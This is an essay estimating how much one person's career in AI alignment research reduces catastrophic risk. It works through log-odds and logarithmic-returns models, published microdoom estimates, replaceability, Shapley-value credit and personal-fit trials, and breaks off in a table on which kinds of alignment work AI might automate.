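People filling sandbags to protect a village from a flood don't know how high the river will rise. Someone who joins late changes the outcome only if the water would have come over the wall without her bags but doesn't with them. She can't know this in advance, but she can estimate the chance if she has some idea how likely the river is to reach each height.

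The graduate has to make the same kind of estimate, but of the difficulty of alignment instead of the height of the river. One way is to measure progress in log odds. Another is to assume that people don't know the difficulty even to within a factor of ten.

### Progress in log odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. One bit of progress doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which is a chance of 9.5%. The last column of the table shows what someone adds if her career contributes a thousandth of a bit of progress, a figure chosen only for illustration.

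| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Gain from a thousandth of a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 17 | 173 in a million |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 33 in a million |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 7 in a million |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 0.07 in a million |

A graph of the chance of success against bits of progress, where each bit doubles the odds of success, is an S-shaped logistic curve, steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. Yudkowsky used it in a 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, to explain why some projects are not worth rescuing. In the dialogue, a security expert puts the odds against a company whose boss takes no interest in security at 1,000,000 to 1. She thinks tactful advice might cut them to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she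 says, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. Going from 15% to 30% takes 1.3 bits of progress, less than the 2.3 bits her advice might give the company.

Each bit of progress counts equally when measured in log odds, but it adds more expected value where the probability of success rises steeply. Work where the probability barely rises still has value when enough is at stake. If the same advice raised humanity's chance of survival from one in a million to five in a million, it would save an expected 32,000 of the people now alive.

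In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in log odds, mainly to motivate people. He thought humanity's chances were so poor that nearly everything anyone did would look pointless in percentage points. In log odds, doubling the odds of survival counts as one bit whatever the starting odds, and people can earn that bit even if humanity loses in the end. The measure also helps people who disagree about the risk discuss a result. An optimist who puts survival at 80% and a pessimist who puts it at 1% can agree that a new method doubles the odds, although the optimist's estimate rises by nine percentage points and the pessimist's by one.

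Maximising expected log odds is a poor rule for choosing between plans, though. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 2% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 10%. The second plan offers about 5% overall, but its average log odds are those of a 1% chance, so the rule favours the first. Yudkowsky answered that people should aim to raise the probability of survival in the long run and use bits as a guide in the short run, because small gains can build on each other. Fourteen bits would raise a 0.01% chance to 62%, with the last bit adding 17 percentage points.

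This is a good reason for a whole field to keep going, but the graduate can't use it to raise her own estimate. If she expects other people to supply 13 of those bits, her forecast should already be about 45%. Yudkowsky agreed that effort matters more where the curve is steep, and wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%.

The graduate's 5% doesn't show where she is on the curve, either. She might be 90% sure that the chance is 0.01% and 10% sure that it is 50%, which also averages to 5%. One bit would then add 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.5, and nearly all of that would come from the unlikely case where the chance is 50%. To estimate what she can add, she has to consider the whole range of difficulties she thinks possible.

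### Difficulty spread over orders of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested how to estimate the returns to extra effort in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that a problem takes a fixed amount of total effort to solve, and that any smaller amount leaves it entirely unsolved.

If someone has no idea of the scale of the problem, she can spread her belief evenly over orders of magnitude. She then thinks the problem is as likely to need between 10,000 and 100,000 person-years as between 100,000 and a million. Let x be the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and let the range extend up to R times x. If the difficulty is somewhere in that range, the chance that N person-years are enough is the share of the range they cover on a logarithmic scale:

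**ln(N/x) / ln R**

For the rest of this calculation, let q be the probability that the difficulty is in the range at all, N the total effort other people will make by the deadline, and t the number of years the graduate will work. Her work raises the chance of success from q·ln(N/x)/ln R to q·ln((N + t)/x)/ln R. Subtracting the first from the second leaves q·ln(1 + t/N)/ln R. Because t is tiny compared with N, ln(1 + t/N) is almost exactly t/N, so

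**added chance of success ≈ q·t / (N·ln R)**

Suppose the graduate thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment needs between 6,000 and 60 million person-years, and that otherwise it is harder still or impossible. If 1,500 people work for ten years before the deadline, N is 15,000. The model gives a 5% chance that they succeed, which matches her forecast. R is 10,000, and its natural logarithm is about 9.2. If she works for five years, she raises the chance of success by 0.5 × 5 / (15,000 × 9.2), or about 18 in a million. That is 18 microdooms, provided that solving alignment would prevent the catastrophe and that her years are as productive as other people's.

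Each doubling of total effort adds 3.8 percentage points, taking the chance from 5% to 8.7% and then to 12.5%. But each doubling needs twice as many new people as the one before. If the field were already twice as large, her five years would add only 9 in a million to the chance.

The model also converts beliefs about difficulty into probabilities for the three cases. If the most humanity could feasibly do is ten times the expected effort, there is a 5% chance that the expected effort is enough, a 12.5% chance that more effort would decide the outcome, and an 82.5% chance that no feasible effort would succeed. If more effort would decide the outcome, the graduate has about a one in 6,900 chance of changing it.

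Some evidence from other fields fits this pattern. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientists make first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources they use grow exponentially. Approvals of new medicines in the United States follow a similar pattern.

These examples support the graduate's estimate only loosely, because they count many discoveries, each useful on its own. In a companion essay on the theory, Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next, and alignment may be such a field. He also notes that returns can be higher when a field is young. One study he cites found that the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields, and with the logarithm of that total in mature ones.

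### How much a pessimist can add

Very different forecasts can imply the same marginal effect. The table applies the formula to several beliefs, each time assuming 15,000 person-years of effort by others and five by the graduate.

| Belief about the effort required | Chance of success by the deadline | Added by five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% that it is 1,000 to 10 million person-years | 15% | 18 in a million |
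| 50% that it is 6,000 to 60 million | 5% | 18 in a million |
| 50% that it is 14,000 to 140 million | 0.4% | 18 in a million |
| 1% that it is 6,000 to 60 million | 0.1% | 0.4 in a million |
| 50% that it is 20,000 to 200 million | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the forecast falls from 15% to 0.4%, but the graduate's contribution stays the same. The people in these rows all think the problem is probably soluble with enough work, but they disagree about how much of the range the expected effort will cover. On the logistic model, someone at 0.4% would add far less than someone at 15% for the same fraction of a bit. A low forecast therefore has different implications under the two models, so the graduate needs to know why hers is low.

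The pessimist in the fourth row doubts that the difficulty is in the range at all. Her contribution is a fiftieth as large, but it would still save about 2,900 of the people now alive in expectation. As long as she can't rule out the difficulties just above the expected effort, a little more work might be enough, so her contribution stays above zero.

It falls to zero if she is certain the problem is unsolvable. It is also zero in the last row, where even the easiest solution needs 5,000 more person-years than people will supply. Cotton-Barratt gives the examples of a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build, and travel to other stars, which nobody can achieve soon. A threshold like this can arise when part of a job is long and predictable. If any solution to alignment had to include 20,000 person-years of routine checking, an early breakthrough on the rest would not be enough. A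 person unsure whether such a threshold exists should reduce her estimate in proportion. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the expected effort falls short of it, her 18 in a million becomes about 5.

A wider range of possible difficulties also lowers her contribution, but slowly. Extending the range from four orders of magnitude to eight, with the same q, halves her contribution from 18 in a million to 9 in a million. Cotton-Barratt thinks uncertainty about the upper limit will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of about ten.

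Ignoring the range altogether is a much larger mistake. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies the same model to all-or-nothing problems and criticises the common appeal that the world isn't quite on track to solve a problem but one more push would do it. Suppose 200 people estimate that alignment needs 15,500 person-years. Others will supply 15,000, and the 200 can add 1,000 between them, so they expect to make the difference. But if there is only a 50% chance that the true figure is between 6,000 and 60 million, the model gives them a 0.35% chance of making the difference. That may still justify the work, and the essay recommends a "moderate fatalism" that accepts that the chance is small without treating it as zero.

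### Learning from failure

If researchers had already spent 15,000 person-years without success, the graduate's probability that the difficulty is in her range would fall only from 50% to 47%. She had expected just a 5% chance of success by then, so she would learn little from the failure. She would then expect the next doubling of effort to add 4.0 percentage points to the chance of success, instead of 3.8, because she could rule out the easiest difficulties, which makes each of the others more likely.

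This calculation treats all effort as a single total, but researchers choose between approaches, and a failure may mean only that they chose a bad one. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies someone who cannot tell whether a failure is due to a bad approach or a hard problem. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy. A year's work on a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard.

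After a year of failure, the probability that the first approach is sound falls to 35%. If a second approach also fails for a year, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 71%. The probability that the first approach is sound then goes back up to 39%, because a sound approach would often fail for a year on a hard problem. In Wu's model, the best strategy therefore alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knew the difficulty would never go back.

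So the graduate should not dismiss an alignment method just because others gave up on it. But repeated failures still lower the whole field's chances of success. In the example, a year's work on a new approach has a 22.5% chance of success at the start and only 15% after the two failures.

### Work that has to be done in sequence

The formula gives the same result for a thousand people working for one year as for one person working for a thousand years. Nate Soares challenges this in *a note about differential technological development*. He imagines that aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years to complete. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that completed all 900 person-years but brought dangerous AI two years closer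 would then guarantee failure.

Readers objected that his examples of sequential work come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. One reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Another reader suggested that rougher methods might be good enough to align AI systems about as capable as people, which could then help align their successors. The disagreement matters most to someone who expects a short deadline. If Christiano is right that there is a high risk of takeover within three years, a theory that takes 25 years to develop would come too late, but many people could test and monitor existing models at once.

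Using AIs as researchers would not remove this limit entirely. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that a factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to test one round of changes before they start the next. Training runs also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. Copies of one model tend to share biases, so they may repeat each other's work. But they can also share code and results without years of education, and Trammell expects this to produce a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

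Suppose AI systems did the equivalent of 1.5 million useful person-years of alignment research before the deadline. In the graduate's model, this would raise the chance of success from 5% to 30%, but five more years of ordinary research would add only 0.18 in a million. She could do more by improving how people direct the AI systems. If she made all that work 0.01% more productive, she would add the equivalent of 150 person-years, which would raise the chance of success by about 5 in a million.

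The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay that the value of work on existential risk depends heavily on when people do it, and that early work to set a field's direction and help it grow is especially useful.

### Deadlines and differences in quality

For many problems, a late solution is still useful. Cotton-Barratt values research on nuclear fusion by how much sooner it would bring cheap power, and using rough figures, he estimates a benefit of $22 for every dollar spent. If extra funding brings fusion forward by a month, society gains a month of cheap power. But a solution to alignment that arrives a month after a catastrophe is worth nothing, so bringing it forward by a month helps only if it then arrives in time.

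Nobody knows how long researchers have before AI transforms the world. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for planning under this uncertainty because evidence about the date is lacking. If 1,500 researchers have only three years, they will supply 4,500 person-years, less than the 6,000 that the graduate considers the minimum, so her work would add nothing. If she gives equal probability to three years and ten, her estimate falls from 18 in a million to 9 in a million.

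Person-years also differ in quality. Soares suggests that finishing the 900 person-years of parallel work might realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. On those figures, only 5% of the time people spend on alignment counts. The graduate would add 20 times the average, or about 360 in a million, if all five of her years were sure to count, and nothing if none of them did.

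## Estimates of what one career adds

The formula for unknown difficulty gave the graduate 18 microdooms for five years' work, but its inputs were only illustrative. Several people have estimated a career's effect using figures they consider realistic. Most posted their results on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, two discussion sites that regularly cover AI risk.

One early attempt is an online calculator based on a method by Cotton-Barratt. The user enters the risk they expect to remain after all future safety work, the number of people they expect to be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and the share of the remaining risk that doubling that number would remove. Someone who enters 10%, 1,000 people and 5% believes that another 1,000 people would together remove half a percentage point of risk, or five microdooms each.

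One user complained of being confused about two numbers instead of one. The calculator's makers agreed that the inputs were hard to estimate but found them easier to guess than the answer. They also suggested a benchmark of one in 10 billion, because fewer than 10 billion people share influence over the future. Anyone whose chance of averting a catastrophe is far below that can probably do more good elsewhere. Five microdooms is 50,000 times the benchmark, but the graduate needs to compare the job with her best alternative, which may also be far above the benchmark.

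### The average and the next person

In 2022, someone considering a career in AI safety posted a table of its expected value under different beliefs. For one set of beliefs, the author assumed a 10% chance that researchers would avert a disaster that was otherwise coming, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. The author concluded that the career looks unimportant only to someone confident that plenty of people will work on safety, that their work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will soon go extinct anyway.

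A reader objected that this division gives each person's average contribution. If returns diminish, 500 people have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 have, so the last person to join adds less than the average. The author added a correction for this. The reader expected the results to fall only a little if each doubling of total effort removed 5–10% of the risk.

How much the correction matters depends on how the chance of success rises with total effort. In the graduate's earlier model, 15,000 person-years of effort gave a 5% chance of success, an average of 17 in a million for every five person-years. Her own five years added slightly more, 18 in a million, because the first 6,000 person-years achieved nothing by themselves. With 30,000 person-years, the average would be 15 in a million, and her five years would add only 9 in a million.

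### The microdoom model

The average and the marginal figure are much further apart in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post from 2023. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that an ideal workforce would be 100,000, and that a workforce of that size would cut the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody. Returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. The published result fits this formula for the cut in risk, in percentage points, with N people:

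**20 × ln(N + 1) / ln(100,001)**

Going from 350 people to 351 lowers the risk by 0.0049 percentage points, or 49 microdooms. The formula also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered it by about 10 points, half of what 100,000 people would achieve. That is an average of about 290 microdooms each, six times what the next person adds. Both estimates come from the same formula, so any reason to doubt that the field has accomplished this much is also a reason to doubt the estimate of 49 microdooms.

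The model assumes that a workforce would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, which is possible only if the risk starts above 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can expect a cut of 5 points at most, so she should reduce the model's result to a quarter of its value or less.

The result also depends heavily on how many people already work on the problem. In January 2023, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 people did, with a 90% chance that the number was between 200 and 1,000 (*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*). The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author's 2022 count was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

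| People already in the field | Microdooms prevented by one more |
|---|---|
| 200 (low end for 2023) | 86 |
| 350 (the model's figure) | 49 |
| 1,100 (2025 count) | 16 |
| 1,700 (2025 count, if it missed half the technical staff) | 10 |
| 3,400 (2030, if growth continues) | 5 |

The 2025 count is rough. Its author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made an intuitive guess. Someone who splits their time between safety and other AI research may not be counted. One reader noticed that the author's figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the latest count might be 50–100% too low. The author replied that part of the rise came from a simpler method, which assumes that each organisation has been its present size every year since its founding.

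Estimates from 2026 are even rougher. The columnist Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. A LessWrong user who asked around that spring heard figures of 1,000 to 2,000. Growth in publications suggests that many more people do some safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 160 AI safety papers at a group of major conferences in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, an eightfold increase in two years. By comparison, the number of people at safety organisations nearly tripled in three years.

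The graduate's work would also be spread over several years, and the field will grow during that time. According to the 2025 analysis, the technical workforce grew by about 21% a year and the non-technical workforce by about 30%. At those rates, the field would have 3,400 people by 2030, and one more person would prevent 5 microdooms.

#### If a few people do most of the good

The 2023 post has a second version, in which a tenth of the people produce 90% of the value. It assumes that the 350 people have together cut the risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. The top 35 then prevent about 2,600 each on average, and the other 315 about 32 each. The published mean is 286 microdooms, but the median person prevents only 31, and someone who outperforms 90% of the field prevents 269, still less than the mean.

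The mean is the right estimate for a newcomer who doesn't know how good she will be, because she might end up in the top group. Once she has evidence of her ability, she can use that instead. These figures again divide up what the existing field achieves, so they overstate what a newcomer adds. If the ratio of median to mean is the same among newcomers, the median recruit to a field of 1,100 would prevent about 1.7 microdooms rather than 16.

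A third version assumes that returns don't diminish. If growth from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, each new person prevents 10 microdooms.

### Comparing a career with donations

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania asked how much money a person would have to give to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, to match an early career in AI safety. The student's answer was about $5 million a year, using these inputs:

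| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed, wrongly, to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Working years before AI transforms the world | 3.6 | Graduation in 2029, transformative AI in about 2033 |
| Research produced | 1.7 average person-years, against 15,000 for the field | Data on output at Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers do 15% of the work |
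| Cut in the risk for each doubling of research | 5% of the risk | A comment on the forum |
| Share of her work that nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Future generations, discounted for other risks and for the chance of recovery |
| Cost of saving a life through donations | $4,000, raised to $5,400 | GiveWell, adjusted because AI may soon save or kill the same people |

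By this estimate, the career is worth about 3,400 lives, or $13.6 million at $4,000 a life. Spreading that over 3.6 years and adjusting for the higher cost of saving a life gives $5.1 million a year.

In May 2026, the student admitted two errors that a member of Samotsvety had pointed out. The group's actual estimate of the risk, from 2022, was 25%. The January 2026 forecast the student had cited for the arrival of transformative AI did not exist; the real one dated from January 2023. The student had used an AI model to find sources and thought other numbers were probably wrong too. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

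The published figure also seems inconsistent with the calculator's inputs. Adding 1.7 person-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling, and multiplying that by the other inputs gives about 1,700 lives, half the published figure. The published figure fits if the calculator first works out what the whole field achieves over about three doublings and then gives the newcomer a proportional share. That would make the figure an average, as in the 2022 table.

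The next table starts from the published result and changes one input at a time. The result is roughly proportional to each of these inputs.

| Change | Yearly donation that matches the career |
|---|---|
| None | $5.1 million |
| Risk of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | $2.6 million |
| Risk of 25%, Samotsvety's real estimate | $170 million |
| 1% of the risk removed per doubling | $1 million |
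| 10% removed per doubling | $10 million |
| Nobody else would have done any of her work | $17 million |
| Only the 8 billion people alive today count | $0.45 million |

The student reported a drop to $1 million if each doubling removes 3% of the risk, but a proportional change would give about $3 million.

The risk has the widest range in the table, but people can at least consult surveys and forecasting tournaments about it. Nobody has measured the cut in risk per doubling, as the student acknowledged. Its range of 5–10% matches the one in the reader's comment on the 2022 table, where it was only a supposition. A better figure is hard to get from experience. The number of people in AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but nobody can say how much that lowered the risk, because AI systems, companies and governments also changed. If the true cut per doubling is 0.1%, the career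 is worth only about $100,000 a year in donations.

### From one life a year to one every five minutes

A LessWrong post from April 2026 gives a low estimate and a middle one, and its author describes the exercise as a rough sketch.

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What the field achieves | 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1 point | 50% chance of cutting it by 5 points |
| People in the field | 10,000 | 2,500 |
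| Time they take | 20 years | 5 years |
| Years of life lost in a catastrophe | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Years of life saved per year of work | About 40 | 1 million |

If 40 years of life count as one life, the low estimate is one life saved per year of work, slightly less than the author thinks a person could save by giving £3,000 a year. The middle estimate is 25,000 lives a year, or one for every five minutes at work. The author also tried a high estimate, in which people live until the heat death of the universe, but gave up because the numbers were too large for the calculator.

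The two estimates differ by a factor of 25,000, mostly because the expected cut in risk (the first row) is 250 times as large in the middle estimate. The other rows each differ by a factor of four to six. Both estimates are averages, since they divide the whole field's effect by the number of people in it.

Another calculation's range is narrower but still wide. A reader of the 2023 microdoom post mentioned a paper that used an older model of AI safety work to estimate that saving a life costs between $16 and $12,000.

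### What would happen if she turned the job down

Most of these estimates treat the newcomer as an extra person, but if she takes a job that someone else would have done, the field may not grow. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declines, the charity hires somebody else who saves nine, and Sophie's taking the job therefore saves only one additional life a week.

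MacAskill used this to argue that many graduates would do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away. Someone else would take the high-paid job if Sophie declined it, but probably wouldn't donate the money. His argument depends on how much of her charity work would get done without her. He assumes 90% in Sophie's case, but 50% in a later calculation. At 50%, she would make a difference of five lives a week. He also concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated in practice.

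Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement, because the replacement can usually find other work. Suppose the graduate takes a job that Ben would have got. Ben takes another alignment job that Carla would have got, and Carla leaves the field. The graduate does 10 units of useful work where Ben would have done 9, and Ben does 8 where Carla would have done 7. The field gains two units, but the simple comparison counts only the first. To estimate her total effect, the graduate would also have to add any good Carla does in her new career and subtract the good she herself would have done elsewhere.

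Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which at first promoted the simple view and later withdrew it. In its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he gives three reasons why a new employee only partly displaces others. The employer may not find anyone else suitable. The person it chooses is probably better than the runner-up, perhaps by a lot. And the runner-up can do good elsewhere. He apologised to people whom the simple view might have put off taking useful jobs.

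These reasons can change the answer a lot. Suppose the graduate would do 10 units of work, and the job has a 30% chance of staying empty if she declines it. Otherwise, a runner-up would take it and do 9 units. By taking the job, she adds an expected 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 units. If the displaced runner-up would do 4 units of useful work elsewhere, she adds 6.5.

#### Applicants and places

Competition for entry-level places in AI safety is intense. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, accepted a third of its applicants in the summer of 2022. Applications have since risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. For the summer of 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications, 126 offers and a waiting list of 63.

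If the graduate declined one of those offers, MATS could offer the place to someone on the waiting list, and that person might do nearly as well. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three groups of fellows. Selectors who predict performance this poorly can't be confident that the last person they accept is better than the first they leave out. But the comparison covers only people MATS accepted, so it doesn't show that the typical rejected applicant would have done as well.

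In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that employers are short of senior people who can supervise others. Organisations can't train many juniors, so they look for researchers who need little supervision. A junior who takes one of a mentor's four places mostly displaces another junior, whereas a researcher who becomes a mentor makes room for four more and is much harder to replace.

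Having many applicants doesn't prove that a particular person is replaceable. The student who compared a career with donations noted that applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year, while the number of working researchers grew by only 25%. The student took this as a sign that a newcomer isn't fully replaceable, since the field was failing to turn applicants into researchers. But it could equally mean that more and more people are ready to fill each job. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field found that many research fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have room for, which supports the student's interpretation, at least for applicants who meet the standard.

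The displaced person may also go into a different kind of work. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* suggests that people drawn to different causes, such as AI safety and animal welfare, could ideally trade places in ways that leave the world better off. According to the post, such trades probably happen less often than they should, because enthusiasm for a cause is hard to swap and job boards give little information about who fits where.

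### Credit and difference

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between the world with her work and the world without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, points out that this measure gives strange results when several people contribute. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though together they gave the world calculus.

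The opposite can happen too. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10 units. If they choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needed both contributions. Their impacts add up to 30, twice the good they actually did.

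Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the people could join. Whoever gives first to the joint project adds nothing, because $1,000 can't pay for it, and whoever gives second adds 15. Averaged over both orders, Alice and Bob get 7.5 each, which adds up to the correct total of 15. By the same rule, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

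Sempere argues that donors who maximise their counterfactual impact will choose the joint project and produce 15 units, whereas donors who maximise their Shapley values will choose the separate projects and produce 20. But Alice's counterfactual impact depends on what Bob does. If she expects him to fund a separate project, her $1,000 would achieve nothing in the joint one, so she will fund a separate project too. They will produce 15 units only if each expects the other to choose the joint project.

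Once Bob has given to the joint project and can't take his money back, Alice can produce 15 units by completing it or 10 by giving elsewhere. She should complete it, even though her share of the credit (her Shapley value) would be only 7.5. Shapley values are useful when people can still decide together, but Alice needs the counterfactual figure because everyone else's choice is settled.

Sempere also applies the rule to hiring, using an example in which an organisation has a position worth 100 units and two equally good applicants have nothing else to do. The organisation's Shapley value is about 67 and each applicant's is about 17. The organisation gets most of the credit because the position wouldn't exist without it, which fits the hiring managers' view that positions are scarcer than people to fill them. If one applicant would accept the job anyway, the other makes no difference by taking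 it, though the division of credit may still be fair.

If all researchers are interchangeable, each one's Shapley value is the field's total effect divided by the number of researchers. Estimates that divide this way therefore measure each researcher's share of the credit. In the microdoom model with 1,100 people, each would get credit for preventing about 111 microdooms, while one more person would prevent only 16.

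### How far the estimates agree

Converting the results to microdooms makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|
| 2023 logarithmic model, 350 people | 49 |
| The same model, 1,100 people | 16 |
| 2023 linear model | 10 |
| Student's calculation, as published | 0.04 |
| Student's calculation, with a 25% risk | 1.3 |
| April 2026 estimate, low | 0.01 |
| April 2026 estimate, middle | 10 |

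The highest estimate is about 5,000 times the lowest. The 2023 post concluded that every model gave at least one microdoom per person, which was true of its three versions but not of later estimates. The student's calculation reaches $5 million a year from only 0.04 microdooms because it counts 90 billion people.

All of the estimates are above zero, and the lowest is about one life saved per year of work. They were almost bound to be positive, because each author assumed that a larger field lowers the risk and credited the newcomer with part of the reduction. None of the default settings allows for work that does harm, and only the student's calculation includes a discount for the chance that someone else would have done the same work.

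When the figures match, they often come from the same guess. The linear model and the middle estimate from April 2026 both give 10 microdooms because both assume that 1,000 people cut the risk by one percentage point, or 10 microdooms each. In the linear model, about 10,000 people cut the risk by 10 points. In the April estimate, 2,500 people cut it by an expected 2.5 points. Similarly, the graduate's earlier 18 and the updated model's 16 both come from logarithmic returns in a field of between 1,000 and 1,500 people.

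These estimates could agree and still all be wrong, because they share an assumption about how much safety work reduces the risk. They would be stronger evidence if each rested on a separate measurement of that effect, for instance from tracing what happened to several research projects with and without an extra person. None does, so a reader who thinks the field can do only a tenth as much as assumed should divide every figure in the table by ten.

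## Choosing a career on these estimates

Even if humanity should put far more effort into alignment, the graduate may be right to turn the job down. If she would prevent only half a microdoom as a weak researcher, but three microdooms by helping a government write technical rules for AI, she should take the government job.

Her options also include supporting roles, donating and work unrelated to AI. Todd thinks people too often assume that only technical researchers can help. In an 80,000 Hours interview in May 2026, he said that many of the groups his organisation surveys and considers effective report a shortage of people for operations, meaning management, hiring, accounts and offices. He also saw a huge need for people in communications, policy and government. An operations manager who saves 20 researchers 5% of their time adds as much research as one more researcher of average ability.

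Donating can do more good than doing the research oneself. Suppose the graduate could give away $60,000 a year as an ordinary software engineer, and a research group needs $150,000 a year to employ one more person. Her gift would pay for 0.4 of a researcher. If that researcher would contribute three times as much as she would, her gift adds 1.2 times what she would add in person. This works only if the group is short of money. Todd's example of such a group is METR, which told him it had about 30 excellent projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. It competes for technical staff with companies that pay huge salaries, and it needs a lot of computing power. Even so, Todd thinks people who can change career will usually do more good that way than by donating.

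By these estimates, some people would do more good in unrelated work. The lowest published estimate, 0.01 microdooms per career, is equivalent to saving about 80 of the people now alive. Someone who believes that estimate could match it in any job by giving $8,000 a year to malaria charities for 40 years.

### Personal fit and the value of a trial

Personal fit is how well a person would do a job compared with the other jobs open to her. It matters a great deal in research if a tenth of the people do most of the good, as in one version of the 2023 microdoom model.

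Suppose the graduate has a 20% chance of being a good fit for alignment research. If she is, her career will prevent 20 microdooms, and if she isn't, it will prevent none. A safe alternative, such as a policy job she already knows she can do well, would prevent 3. Committing to research blindly is worth 0.2 × 20, or 4. Now suppose she can spend a tenth of her career on a test that shows for certain whether she is a good fit, and then choose. Her expected result is:

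**0.9 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3) = 5.76**

The test is worth taking even though it has an 80% chance of sending her back to the safe job. The table adds two variations.

| Plan | Microdooms prevented |
|---|---|
| Take the safe job | 3 |
| Commit to research blindly | 4 |
| Test first, at the cost of a tenth of the career | 5.76 |
| The same, but the test fails a fifth of good fits and passes a tenth of poor ones | 4.93 |
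| Start the research job, and leave after a tenth of the career if the fit is poor | 6.16 |

The last plan does best because a good researcher does useful work during the trial. This assumes she will be willing to leave and the safe job will still be available.

In this example, a perfect test beats committing without one as long as it takes less than 37.5% of her career. A tenth of a 40-year career is four years, enough for most of a doctorate. If she expects people to have only three more years of influence over AI, a tenth of that time is less than four months.

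She can run a useful trial in that time. Todd advises taking a crash course in the field, then asking people at organisations that interest her how to spend the next three months to have the best chance of a job there. He also recommends producing a piece of real work to show them, and applying both for jobs and for fellowships, which last from three months to two years. If nobody makes her an offer, he suggests spending a year or two learning a useful skill somewhere else. He warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. But she can learn little about her fit from one rejection, since MATS found that applications were a poor guide to how mentors later rated its fellows.

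Her present interests may be a poor guide too. Todd regards "follow your passion" as a trap (EconTalk, 2026). In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and most wanted to remain a philosopher. She tried evidence-based policy, moved from there into AI policy, and came to lead the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd says she now finds the work very interesting. A careers adviser is more likely to remember people like her than people who tried a new field and disliked it, but her story shows why trying a field can be more informative than introspection.

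### What a person can add when AI does the research

A graduate who tests her fit for today's research jobs may be testing herself for work that AI agents will soon do. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment already proposed and tested their own fixes for known failures. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates the kinds of work that AI might take over:

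| Type | What it involves | Prospects for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for | Likely to come soonest, because it needs much the same skills as research on making AI more capable |
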